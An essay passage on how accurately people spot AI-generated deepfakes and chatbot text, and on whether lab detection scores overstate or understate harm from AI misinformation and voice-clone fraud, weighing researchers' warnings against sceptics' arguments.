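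Groh and colleagues' participants identified 72% of fabricated videos when the researchers asked about fabrication, but voiced suspicion of only 32% when they didn't. Josephs and colleagues' participants caught fewer deepfakes when fakes were rare, when the clips were short and when they had to count digits. People also do worse when they read a conversation than when they take part in one, and much of what they see online is other people's conversations. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who read transcripts of earlier Turing tests were less accurate than those who had asked the questions. The readers judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they judged real people to be.

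According to the Safety Report, one study found that detection software did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the datasets researchers normally use to test it.

Detection scores may not be an upper limit on how well people spot fakes in real life, because tests remove the things people normally rely on, such as a known source, other people's comments or the chance to ring the child who supposedly called. The commenters who distrusted the fake recording of General al-Burhan, for example, mostly relied on such context.

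People don't always use the context available to them. A German government survey, as Biometric Update reports, found that a third of people had never used common methods for uncovering deepfakes, and that only 19% had checked whether a source was reliable. But one person who checks can warn thousands, so a low rate of checking doesn't rule out a large effect. The survey also can't measure how often people rejected a post simply because they distrusted the person who shared it.

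Part of the disagreement comes from the word "accuracy". When fakes are rare, someone who never suspects anything is nearly always right, so overall accuracy in daily life can easily exceed any test score. The claim that test scores are an upper limit makes more sense for the hit rate of a lone viewer who judges the same fakes using only eyes and ears. Even then it doesn't always hold, since Groh and colleagues' participants caught slightly more of the fabricated speeches when these were rarer. Laboratory scores set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of people who end up deceived.

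The two possible errors also differ greatly in size. If 40% of people detect a fake in a test, 60% are fooled. If nobody detects it in daily life, the test score understates harm by a factor of 1.67 at most. If context leads 95% of viewers to dismiss it, the test score overstates harm by a factor of 12. A laboratory score used as a cautious estimate in a threat model is therefore unlikely to underestimate this term by much, but it may overestimate it badly.

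### Warning or false alarm

Some researchers read near-chance scores as a warning that people are losing some of the protection they used to get from noticing that a picture or voice was wrong. In Das's comparison for Epoch AI, which is among the newest evidence, people's accuracy on images fell from about 71% for early Midjourney models to 54% for recent ones. One of the researchers behind the Turing tests of chatbots told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

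Others think the fears are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that more false content has little effect because people already have more than they can read, and a small minority who seek it out consume most of it. They think more realistic content adds little, since people who spread falsehoods could already make convincing ones and often don't bother. They also expect personalized messages to have little effect, because these are hard to deliver and persuade only slightly better than general ones. In terms of the harm model, they believe the damage is limited by attention and belief, not by the share of people who take an item for genuine.

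The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some support, citing theoretical work and simulations which suggest that distribution costs and the difficulty of persuasion will limit the effects. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay on AI and elections. After the 2024 elections, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The eight-week trial of covertly persuasive chatbots, in which many participants never encountered the topic, also fits this view.

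Critics answer that a lack of evidence shows how little researchers can see. Scott Brennen and colleagues (2025) take this position in a Brookings article whose title describes researchers as "still working in the dark" on AI and elections. Meta's figure has the weakness they worry about, since fact-checkers can't count AI content they never saw or didn't recognize. It is also two years old, and video generators have improved a great deal since.

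The critics' most useful evidence concerns the number of attempts. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones. The increase in output had little to do with realism. Simon and colleagues could reply that more articles don't mean more readers. The experiment doesn't test this because the researchers gave participants the articles.

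Both sides of this argument could be right, because they are mostly discussing different terms. People may be close to chance at spotting recent images while most false posts still change few minds. The sceptics' case is weaker for fraud. It rests on people choosing what to read and most of them ignoring the rest, but nobody chooses to receive a call in a relative's cloned voice. A fraudster can also make a profit when 99 people in 100 hang up, as long as the calls are cheap enough. To judge how far the reassuring findings on elections carry over to fraud, researchers would need to know how many such calls people receive and how many of them pay. The police and telephone companies are better placed than psychologists to collect those numbers.
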